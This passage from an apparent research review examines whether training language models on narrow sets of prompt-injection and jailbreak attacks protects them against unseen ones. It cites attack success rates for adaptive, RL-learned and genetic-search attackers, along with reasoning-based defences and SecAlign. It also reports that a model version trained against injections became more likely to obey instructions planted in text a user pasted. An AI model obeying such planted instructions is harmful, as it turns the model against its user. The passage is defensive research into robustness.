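Missing techniques would matter less if training a model on many known attacks also protected it against unknown ones. In the most quoted figures, which come from prompt injection, training that included narrowly clustered attacks appears to have made a model worse at resisting an unseen family of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite this result as evidence that a red team's narrow range of attacks also limits what the defender can resist.

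The original study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), started with a training set of fixed attacks for a small model, Qwen3-4B, and added attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker that learns from its successes. The added attacks clustered on two templates. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on attacks not used in training and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed. The last column comes from a version that also learned to check whether each action served the user's task.

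| Measure | Before | Trained on fixed and clustered attacks | Also trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, InjecAgent family | 25.7% | 30.7% | Not reported |
| ASR, average of unseen fixed attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| ASR, adaptive genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

Attack success on InjecAgent did rise, but the rise is weak evidence. The "before" model appears to be the one with no defence, since its other scores match, rather than a model trained on the fixed attacks alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the clustered attacks from that of the fixed ones. On average, the same training made the model more resistant to unseen attacks. The rise amounts to 21 more successful attacks in 420 test cases. If the two runs were independent samples, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one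 time in ten.

He and colleagues also compared attackers with and without a reward for using unfamiliar strategies. They divided each run into phases, trained a fresh defender on each phase's attacks and tested it on another unseen family. From the first phase to the last, the ASR against the defenders rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trends favour variety, but the absolute ASRs are less convincing, because the first defender from the run without the reward was already as good as the last one from the run with it.

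Their full method, which combines varied training attacks with reasoning about the user's task, kept the ASR of all six adaptive attacks they tried below 10%. Some of that protection probably comes from the reasoning, which greatly reduced the ASR in the table even when the training attacks were narrow. A defence that checks whether an action serves the user doesn't need to recognise the attacker's technique. There is no equally simple check for jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the user.

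The most relevant evidence for jailbreaks is *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026). According to Damianakis and Psounis, it found that models resisted unseen attacks better as the training attacks covered more skills, with the amount of training data held fixed. This control matters because a broader training set is usually also larger. Damianakis and Psounis also cite the HarmBench paper, in which training against one attack protected least against attacks unlike it.

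Training models against only a few kinds of attack has had mixed results. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, those versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text a user pasted. SecAlign, a defence trained on only two simple kinds of injection, also resisted stronger kinds that were not in its training data, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor.

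Breadth therefore probably helps, especially against new attacks that reuse or recombine familiar techniques. None of these results shows how much it helps against techniques unlike any in the training set, which are also the hardest to count with the estimators.
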